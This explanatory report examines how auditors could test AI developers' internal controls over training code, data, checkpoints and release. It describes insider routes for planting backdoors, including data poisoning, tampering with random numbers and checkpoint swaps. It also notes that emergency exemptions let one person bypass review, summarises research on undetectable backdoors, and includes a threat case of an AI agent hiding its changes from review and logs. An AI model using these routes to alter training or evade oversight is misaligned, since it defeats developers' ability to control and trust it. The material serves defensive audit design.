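# Auditing AI developers' internal controls over training code, data and pipelines

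## What an internal-control audit is and how it carries over to AI training

An internal-control audit is an independent examination of the rules and technical barriers an organisation uses to prevent or detect errors and unauthorised acts in its own work. The best-known form is financial. Auditors of large American companies examine both the published accounts and how the company produced them, including who could enter a payment, who had to approve it, and what record it left.

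An auditor can examine an AI developer in much the same way. The audit covers the training pipeline, meaning the code, data, settings, computers and people that turn raw data into a released model. The auditor asks who could change any of these, whose approval each change needed, what the logs recorded, and whether anyone could act alone. This is different from what developers call evaluations, which test the finished model's behaviour.

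Controls must address both honest mistakes, such as an engineer's faulty data filter, and deliberate acts by insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the pipeline, from an intern to the chief executive. A change is unauthorised if it did not get the approval that the organisation's own rules require. Many controls that catch mistakes do little against an insider who knows how they work, so it helps to assess each control separately against mistakes and deliberate acts.

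### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The financial version of the audit comes from the U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which was meant to make corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and that the report gives their conclusions. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. For an AI developer, the equivalent of this fraud rule would be a duty to report any unauthorised change, even a harmless one, by a person who also approves other people's changes.

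Section 404(a) also requires management to publish an assessment each year of whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Under 404(b), the accounting firm that audits the company must attest to that assessment, and it tests the controls itself to do so. The Act as amended exempts smaller companies and "emerging growth companies", a class of newer public companies, from 404(b).

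That exemption may soon cover most listed companies. The outside attestation now applies to "large accelerated filers" and the smaller "accelerated filers". In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, proposed to abolish the smaller class, require the attestation only from the larger one, and make that class harder to enter. A large accelerated filer would need at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million, and at least 60 consecutive months of reporting history, up from 12. The law firm Seyfarth, in *Less Is More?* (2026), described the proposal as not yet final. Another law firm, Cooley, noted in *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) that management would still have to make its own assessment. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote to the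 regulator that about 81% of the domestic companies it had analysed would have no attestation by default. Under the proposal, even a very large AI developer that listed its shares would go about five years before an outside auditor had to attest to its financial controls.

The attesting auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the same Act to oversee company auditors. The auditor works from the top down, first considering what could go materially wrong in the accounts, then looking at company-wide controls, including those against override (the use of authority to set a control aside), and only then selecting controls over particular kinds of entry. A common technique is the walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems into the financial records, questioning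 staff along the way. An AI auditor could do the same with a single training example or code edit, following it from the person who introduced it to the weights of a released model (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour).

The auditor tests each important control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people actually operate it that way. For example, two-party review requires a second qualified person to approve a change before it takes effect. If the author of a change can switch this rule off, the design is faulty, even if everyone has followed the rule so far. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, the control is not operating effectively, though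 its design may be sound. *FISCAM* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office manual for auditing computer controls, adds an implementation test between these two, which checks whether the control exists and staff have put it into use.

The PCAOB and the GAO also treat time differently, which matters a lot for AI. An AS 2201 opinion applies as of the end of the fiscal year. If the company replaced a weak control in the autumn, and the new one has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. The GAO definition of operating effectiveness includes whether staff applied the control at the relevant times during the audit period, how consistently they applied it, and who applied it. Suppose a developer trained a model from February to June and tightened its controls in September. An AS 2201 opinion in December could be favourable and correct,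 but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about the model. A control audit of training has to cover the whole period in which the developer made the model, starting from when it gathered the data.

Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, and a control can count as effective even if staff sometimes failed to follow it. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists mathematical errors, misapplied accounting rules and intentional misstatement as sources of false accounts. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

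The standard's test for how serious a flaw is carries over especially well to AI training. Under the standard, severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop a misstatement, not on whether one has occurred. An auditor can therefore find a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error could go uncaught, in a company whose accounts are entirely correct. Similarly, an AI developer's controls can fail the audit even if nobody has found anything wrong with its models.

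### General controls over computers, and their counterparts in training

Companies keep their accounts in software, so many accounting controls are code, such as a check that blocks a second payment of the same invoice. That check offers little protection if a clerk can edit the program. Auditors therefore examine IT general controls, which protect the systems that the specific controls run on. *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley*, a guide from the IT Governance Institute, groups these controls into program development, program change, computer operations, and access to programs and data. The same four categories fit a training pipeline fairly well.

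| Heading | In accounting systems | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Access to programs and data | Who can log in to the ledger, read its data or alter its code | Who can read or write training code, datasets, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the final weights |
| Program change | Approval and testing of each change; one person writes it and another installs it | Two-party review of changes to code, settings and data filters, including repairs during a run |
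| Program development | Testing and sign-off before a new system goes live; checks on data carried over from the old one | Approval of a new training method or dataset before its first use; checks on the conversion of raw data |
| Computer operations | Who can schedule and start jobs; monitoring; backups | Who can start, stop or resume a training run, and from which checkpoint; monitoring; custody of checkpoints |

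The controls drawn from accounting are ordinary practice. *ASA 315 Appendix 6* (2021), from the Australian auditing standards board (AUASB), lists controls that separate the ability to make a change from the ability to move it into the live system, along with controls over who may schedule jobs. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (2023) adds approval of emergency changes and limits on programmers' access. Emergency changes matter in AI training because a run that crashes at night needs a quick repair, and someone who wanted to avoid review could do so by calling a change a repair.

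Accounting controls don't fully carry over to training data. A false accounting entry usually damages the balances it feeds into, but the accounting software still works as before. Training data shape the model itself, so a batch of altered examples can change how it behaves on inputs that look nothing like them. Changes to data therefore need the same approval as changes to code, whereas an accountant might be content to restrict access.

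The other difficulty is the line between development and live use. The Australian example depends on there being a live system, and a bank knows which of its systems are live. A research organisation runs many experiments, lets researchers launch their own, and may later promote one to be the base of a product. If the strict controls begin only at promotion, they come too late to stop an insider from tampering with the experiment. The auditor has to decide early which runs to audit, and has to include every checkpoint from which a released model descends.

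### What an insider could change at each stage

Developers differ in detail, but the making of a large language model follows a common order.

AI training begins with data collection. Staff gather text, code and images from the web, licensed sources and contractors, then remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. An insider could add documents, relabel examples or loosen a filter to let particular material through. Loosening a filter may take only a one-line edit that looks just like a mistake.

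In pretraining, the next stage, a program starts from random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months, typically so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result depends on the data, the order of the examples, the training code, settings such as the size of each adjustment, and the random numbers that fix the starting weights. Long runs also stop and restart from checkpoints, so someone who can replace a checkpoint can alter the model without changing the code or the data.

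In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant using example answers, human ratings of different answers, and automatic scores that reward some outputs over others. The datasets are much smaller than in pretraining and are designed to shape behaviour directly, so an insider could alter the model's behaviour with fewer changes. The insider could change the ratings, the instructions to the raters, or the code that computes the reward.

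Evaluation doesn't normally change the weights, but its results determine whether the model is released. An insider could alter the test questions, the scoring or the pass mark, or could submit one checkpoint for testing and release another. At release, engineers often compress the weights, add standing instructions and filters, and copy everything to the servers that handle users' requests. An insider could make a substitution at any of these steps. The defence is a lineage record, which links the deployed model to the exact code, data, settings and earlier checkpoints used to produce it.

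*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a theoretical paper, offers a way to check this inventory for gaps. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its planter chose, and the paper lists the routes by which information about such a condition can get into a model. It can enter through the labels of poisoned data, training inputs tuned for the purpose, the randomness of training, or direct changes to the weights. It can also arrive after training, as a secret in the input or through an outside service that the model consults. Controls over data cover the first two routes. The others depend on controls over random numbers, checkpoints and the release system, which a developer could easily treat as reliability issues and leave out of its security rules.

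### Why examine the process when one can test the model

A control audit is useful largely because tests of the finished model can miss hidden faults. Suppose an insider has trained a model to misbehave only when an input contains a particular 40-bit pattern. A random input matches it about once in 1.1 trillion tries (2^40), so a billion random tests would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding it. A clever tester does better than random search by examining the weights or looking for suspicious responses. There is a partial mathematical answer to how much better a tester can do in the worst case.

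Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that no efficient test will detect, where "efficient" means running in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to turn any input into a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Their first construction works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. It builds a digital signature check into the classifier. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, though someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check. Their second construction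 applies to a narrow family of models, networks with one hidden layer built on random features. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even given the full weights and training data, assuming that certain lattice problems used in post-quantum cryptography are hard in the worst case.

These theorems are far removed from modern language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept because a network is normally trained further after its random initialization, and they left open whether the backdoor would survive that training. But they did rule out any general guarantee that enough testing will expose whatever a trainer has hidden.

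Kaneko has since narrowed this danger by showing that the hidden condition cannot have cryptographic protection if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples and the training inputs come from the same distribution as those on which the backdoor must work. A procedure that installs the condition from labelled examples also learns it, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the condition. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no configuration produced a backdoor that was both effective and unrecoverable.

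This theorem is less useful to an auditor than it first seems, because the defender in it already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply such examples, and an auditor who does not suspect a backdoor will not have any. The theorem also does not cover tampering with the random numbers or editing the weights directly, which are the routes the stronger constructions use. If anything, the two papers together suggest that controls on these routes are the hardest to replace with testing. A developer that reviews every dataset but lets any engineer overwrite a checkpoint has protected the route where detection is more likely to succeed and left open one where it is less likely to.

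Backdoors are only one reason to look at the organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm inside the company before any outsider uses it. They conclude that even rigorous tests of models cannot, on their own, settle a developer's safety and security claims. The audits they propose are far wider than a control audit of the pipeline and also cover misuse by customers and social harms. Brundage and colleagues also think auditors should be able to see non-public information, including information about training processes.

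### A sound process does not prove a sound model

The weakness of this approach is that good controls establish who changed what and who approved it, but not whether the result is safe. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* describes internal controls as procedures "designed to reasonably ensure compliance with the company's policies", and a company can faithfully follow a policy that is wrong. Training can produce unintended behaviour even when everyone has approved the code and data. For example, a stranger can plant text on a public website, and a collection process that follows the company's policies will still gather it.

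Financial auditors have a partial remedy that AI auditors lack. AS 2201 requires them to combine the audit of controls with an audit of the accounts, so they also check the balances against accounting rules that define a misstatement. No comparable rule defines what a model's weights should be. Evaluations are the nearest substitute for that second audit, and they have the limits just described. Control audits and evaluations each cover some of what the other misses, so neither replaces the other.

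A client can verify the whole training computation and still accept a backdoored model. In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a mathematical proof that it followed the procedure would be valid. Disclosing the random numbers afterwards does not help, because they look properly random. The researchers suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. For an auditor, a log of the random numbers used in a run is therefore weaker evidence than a control over who could choose them.

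### An invented developer for worked examples

Larkfield, an invented AI developer with invented figures, illustrates the arithmetic of a control audit. It has 2,000 staff, of whom 500 can change the training repositories, the shared stores of training code and settings. One hundred engineers are qualified to review these changes. Each year Larkfield merges 50,000 changes, meaning it accepts them into the shared copy from which training runs start. That averages 100 changes for each person with access and 500 for each reviewer, or two approvals per reviewer on each of the year's 250 working days.

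Suppose Larkfield requires a qualified reviewer other than the author to approve every change, and 99.9% of changes comply. The remaining 50 each year go in without review. If one change in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and mistakes are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, then about one serious mistake every two years enters without a second person having looked at it. That is a good record for a defence against carelessness, provided the reviewers read what they approve.

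Now suppose the 50 exceptions were emergency repairs, and any of the 500 people with access can declare an emergency. All 500 can then bypass the control whenever they choose. If one of them did so to plant a backdoor, the number of exceptions that year would rise from 50 to 51, and the compliance rate would still round to 99.9%.

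## Who asks for the audit, by what criteria, and who may do it

Whether Larkfield's 50 emergency repairs count as failures depends on the rule the auditor applies. If the rule requires a second person to approve every change, Larkfield broke it 50 times. If Larkfield wrote an emergency exemption into the rule, it complied every time, although anyone with access can still act alone. The choice of criteria can therefore decide the result before any testing starts. Most agreements and laws that now bear on such audits leave this choice largely to the developer, and few deal with changes to training code or data.

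### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page declaration built around "four layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, what they can do and whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team should make sure these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they do. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

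The arrangement resembles Sarbanes-Oxley, but its controls monitor the model's behavior. A monitor that runs during training might detect that a model has begun trying to break into other computers. It would probably miss an engineer replacing a file of reward scores without approval if the model kept behaving well. A company could satisfy all four layers without limiting who can edit its training code.

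The National Law Review quotes another passage that allows a broader reading. Under that passage, developers should have "robust internal processes and controls" to ensure that their technology behaves as intended. Change control is arguably one of these processes, so an auditor who wants to examine it could cite the passage. A developer that does not want to open its repositories could cite the narrower wording of the layers.

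The accord has no legal force or penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an essay by a former negotiator of national security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the layers, and that they use the firmer word "will" only for their regular meetings on standards. This reading is slightly harsh, because the signatories also wrote that each of their companies is "committed to doing this", but they set no test for whether a company has met that commitment. Some large developers are outside the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

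The White House has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by the same day. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before the standards are ready. This could be useful if the auditor spends the month challenging weak drafts, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. The White House also said the auditor's task is to "monitor model safety", which is closer to operating a control than to auditing one.

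A federal report due around the start of February 2027 could still widen the subject. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its announcement on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### State, federal and European rules

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, comes closer to covering the training pipeline. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. That wording clearly covers an engineer who overwrites a checkpoint, but probably not one who loosens a data filter, because the approved training run then alters the weights.

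SB 53 does not require an outside audit of the framework, but it prohibits materially false statements about whether the developer complies with it. This prohibition gives developers a reason to keep the framework vague, which makes it nearly useless as an audit criterion. A precise rule, such as two-party review of all training code, gives an auditor something to test but exposes the developer to legal risk if staff ignore it.

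Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, but models change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit would have to cover about three releases, and three or four more would appear before 2028 begins.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state enrolment scheme for AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, set a rule on who may change training code.

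The FRONTIER Act from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers, according to *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of developing its own successors and people play only a small part. Of the federal proposals, this one bears most directly on the pipeline, because an AI agent that writes training code makes changes that somebody ought to approve. But human insiders make the same kinds of changes, and an audit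 limited to AI involvement could leave theirs unexamined.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security measures explicitly cover insiders, with background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. An auditor can test whether a developer does both. But a background check does not protect against an employee who decides to do harm after passing it, and a data check can miss tampering. Neither measure requires a second person to approve a change. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may use their own staff for this.

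Securities law could also impose these duties. Congress could extend the certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley from financial reporting to AI safety controls, so that chief executives would certify the controls over training as well as the accounts. This approach could use the existing penalties for false certification and the existing regulator for auditors. But securities law exists mainly to protect investors, and a backdoor could endanger the public without affecting the share price much. The certifications would also not cover developers that have no reporting duties to the securities regulator. If Congress tied the outside attestation to the existing filer classes, the pending proposal to relax those classes would delay attestation for newly listed developers.

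### How far the auditor relies on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. The levels do not list controls, so an auditor needs separate criteria. At AAL-1, which the researchers regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and gets a fuller view of risks across the organisation. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

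AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet. They want access to grow with the level of assurance and to include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

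The assurance level a control audit needs depends on the rank of the insider involved. An engineer who tampers with a dataset is deceiving the employer as well as the auditor, so the company has good reason to hand over honest logs, and an AAL-2 audit might well find the gap the engineer used. If the chief executive ordered the change, the company may supply false records, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out. On this scale, no audit available today can rule out a deception organised by the company's leadership. AAL-1 seems too low even for the engineer's case, because an auditor who looks mainly at one finished system has little reason to ask who could edit the code behind it.

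Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For a training pipeline, a new computing cluster or a second code repository would be an obvious trigger, because the auditor would not have tested it.

### Which catalogues contain a testable rule

The auditor can borrow criteria from existing catalogues of controls, though their authors wrote most of them with other systems in mind.

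The most precise criteria are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CM-3, on configuration changes, requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, review and approve each such change, and keep records. AC-5, on separation of duties, requires it to identify the duties that different people must hold and set access rights accordingly. CM-5(4), an optional enhancement on dual authorisation, suits this purpose even better because it requires two people to authorise changes to components the organisation names. An auditor can test that requirement by trying, with permission, to make a change alone.

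CM-5(4) is optional because it is in none of NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A developer could truthfully claim to meet the high baseline while letting one engineer alter a training run alone. A developer that adopts the enhancement also chooses which components it covers, and could include code repositories but omit datasets and checkpoints. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay that named training data, reward code and checkpoints as controlled components would remove much of this discretion.

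Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). One criterion (CC8.1) requires the company to authorise, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", which fits a training pipeline well. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. The company describes the system that the auditor will examine, and this description can easily leave out the research cluster, because customers mostly want to know about the service that holds their data. Anyone relying on a developer's SOC 2 report therefore needs to check first whether the system it describes includes training.

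ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and certification firms audit companies against it. Its controls deal directly with AI development, covering documentation, the system's life cycle and the origin of data. An auditor can check that these processes exist and that staff follow them. However, the standard does not require a developer to stop one person from acting alone, and a company can leave out controls if it justifies the omission.

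The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, issued auditing guidelines for model providers in June 2026. Its AI Controls Matrix developed from an older catalogue for cloud services, which required separation of duties, restrictions on unauthorised changes and a procedure for emergency exceptions. These are useful headings for a training audit, though the auditor must still decide how many people have to approve a change to a dataset.

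Larkfield's emergency exemption shows how much the choice matters.

| Criteria | Likely treatment of a repair that one engineer declares an emergency and merges alone |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53, high baseline | May pass, if Larkfield has left emergency repairs out of the changes it controls |
| SP 800-53 with CM-5(4) applied to the training repositories | Fails, because only one person authorised the change |
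| SOC 2 | Depends on the auditor's judgement; the AICPA's guidance expects a process for approving emergency changes, and Larkfield has none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably passes, if Larkfield has documented the exemption and follows it |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix | Depends on whether the auditor accepts a procedure in which nobody else takes part |

An auditor concerned with insiders would do best to start from CM-5(4) and write down what it covers. One workable version requires a qualified person other than the author to approve any change to code, data, settings or checkpoints before it takes effect in an audited run. Larkfield's emergency repairs would fail this test. Its managers may reasonably object that a crashed run is expensive and that a second engineer is not always available at night. Larkfield should then either pay for a second engineer on call or accept the finding and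 explain it to the board.

### Who could carry out the audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors of a company who examine its controls and report to the board. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the surrounding systems and of governance. Controls over training fall mostly under systems, which include access controls and logging, and partly under governance, which includes controls over override. The researchers judge that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to systems audits, which depend less on scarce AI specialists than model audits do. An experienced bank auditor could probably test whether a repository enforces two-party review, but recognising a suspicious change to a reward function takes someone with experience writing reward functions.

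Internal auditors are also supposed to have unrestricted access, and they can return every month. But they rank below the chief executive, whom they may need to report. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve real independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies. They favour a hybrid, in which an internal head of audit directs outside specialists and gives each of them only the access the task requires.

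Accounting and certification firms know how to test controls and already have professional rules on evidence and independence. Gomez and colleagues report that developers already hold ISO and SOC 2 security certifications, but found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers controls across the whole organisation. The firms are starting to add technical testing. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of agents, which the auditors repeat every quarter. Those tests cover agents that customers use, so alone they would reveal little about how a developer trained the underlying model.

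Specialist evaluators, by contrast, understand training, and some have recently gained considerable access to it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Depending on the task, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. A control auditor would ask for much of the same access, but none of the four firms' tasks, as OpenAI describes them, is to establish who could have changed the code without approval. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and Transluce will look for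 gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic has gone further towards placing outsiders inside the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, led by its AI business Faculty, would work at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how staff build them, and speak directly to employees. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

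Embedded evaluators might learn things that a visiting auditor cannot, such as that an engineer bypassed review during a late-night repair or that reviewers approve everything on Fridays. But to audit the controls, they would also need a complete list of changes, a method for choosing which to test and a written criterion for failure. An evaluator who relies on what colleagues mention will mostly hear about honest mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

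Giving an embedded evaluator an employee's access also adds to the insider risk that the audit is meant to address. A control auditor doesn't need to write to a repository, so read-only access should be enough for nearly all the work. For sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, time limits and clean rooms (controlled environments for inspecting information).

### Independence and payment

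Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in an article for Fortune that the accord leaves the word "independent" undefined (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because nobody has settled who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped to design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it.

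Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, makes a similar appeal and adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both have a clear commercial interest, but the gap is real, and the National Law Review also lists it, along with the absence of any testing method or duty to publish the results. The remedy deserves more suspicion, because accreditation built around existing assurance firms could exclude small research groups that understand training better than the firms do.

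More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a stricter minimum standard for embedded evaluators in a public letter on 18 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They want evaluators not to be owned or governed by any frontier developer, to have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

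Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the two companies agreed a multiyear partnership last year, under which 30,000 people were to train on Anthropic's Claude models, and that Accenture launched a security product built on Claude in March. US rules bar a financial auditor from most direct business relationships with its audit client. An Accenture evaluator who found that Anthropic's engineers could bypass review would be criticising the company whose models Accenture's own product is built on. The evaluator might still report the problem, but someone reading a favourable report could not tell whether such a finding had been left out.

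METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and The Straits Times reported that METR and Anthropic held talks on the assumption that METR would use its own funds. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties may matter more in a control audit than in model testing, because the auditor might have to name a colleague or friend who approved changes without reading them.

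Payment by the audited company is the hardest of these problems to avoid. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and has argued that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the board's audit committee appoints the auditor and a public regulator inspects the work. AI audits have no such regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

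A developer could adopt several of these terms now. The independent board committee could choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance, and the contract could let the auditor widen the scope without management's consent. These terms offer some protection against an executive who wants a particular repository left alone, but less if the executive also controls the board. Even an independent auditor may have little effect if management can ignore the report. Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". For controls over training, the most useful such tool would be a rule against releasing a model while the controls over its training have an unresolved material weakness.

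## Deciding which mistakes and which insiders the controls must stop

Two-party review works well against a tired engineer's mistakes but poorly against two engineers who have agreed to plant a backdoor. An auditor therefore has to decide whom a control must stop before judging whether it is strong or whether a weakness in it is material. If the audit plan leaves this out, a favourable opinion may rest on tests of whether the control stops only careless people.

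### Five cases, from an honest mistake to an AI agent

The cases below run roughly from easiest to hardest to stop. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat analysis for the think tank IAPS, describes many of the same motives and kinds of access but groups them differently.

| Case | Likely motive | Access | What concealment requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | None | Whatever the job allows | Nothing, though someone may later hide an embarrassing error |
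| Lone employee | A grievance, ideology, or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service | One account, plus knowledge of the monitoring and its gaps | A change that looks like ordinary work, or a route around review |
| Colluding employees | The same motives, shared or paid for | The combined rights of the group, often those of both author and approver | Silence from everyone involved, and approvals that look normal |
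| Executive with authority over the controls | Personal power, or pressure to meet a deadline | The power to order changes, grant exceptions and influence an investigation | A plausible business reason, and subordinates who comply or don't understand |
| AI agent with pipeline access | Goals that training produced unintentionally, or that an insider planted | The permissions of its tools, which it can use very often | Work that passes review, and no revealing trace in its logs or written reasoning |

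Someone who makes a mistake isn't trying to get past the control. Suppose a data filter skips very small files. A careless engineer will put bad data in a small file only by chance, but an insider who knows about the gap will use it every time. Auditors can therefore learn little about the other four cases from an error rate measured on ordinary work.

Colluding is harder for an insider than acting alone, and Larkfield's figures give a rough idea of how much harder. Suppose that its 100 reviewers are among the 500 people who can change the training repositories, and that each of the 500 has a one in 10,000 chance of being willing to plant a backdoor in a given year. While anyone can declare an emergency and skip review, one willing person is enough, and Larkfield should expect one about once in 20 years. If it closes that route, a backdoor needs two willing people, at least one of them a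 reviewer. The 500 people form 44,950 such pairs, so if willingness is independent, Larkfield should expect a willing pair about once in 2,200 years.

The second figure is far too optimistic. Willing people look for each other, and a foreign service that has recruited one engineer can try to recruit another. An author who can choose the reviewer needs only one accomplice out of 100, or one reviewer who approves without reading. Still, the calculation shows what two-party review can achieve against a lone employee, and how much that depends on reviewers being independent and attentive.

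Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders often have override authority over security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. Junior researchers have more direct access to data and weights, and attract less attention when they use it. A senior leader will often need a junior researcher to make the change, so the control depends partly on whether subordinates can refuse an order and report it safely.

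Outsiders can also be behind some of these cases. A foreign intelligence service that steals an engineer's password looks like a lone employee in the logs, and one that recruits two engineers creates a case of collusion. A stranger who puts harmful text on a public website has no account with the developer, so only the controls over data collection can keep that text out of the training data.

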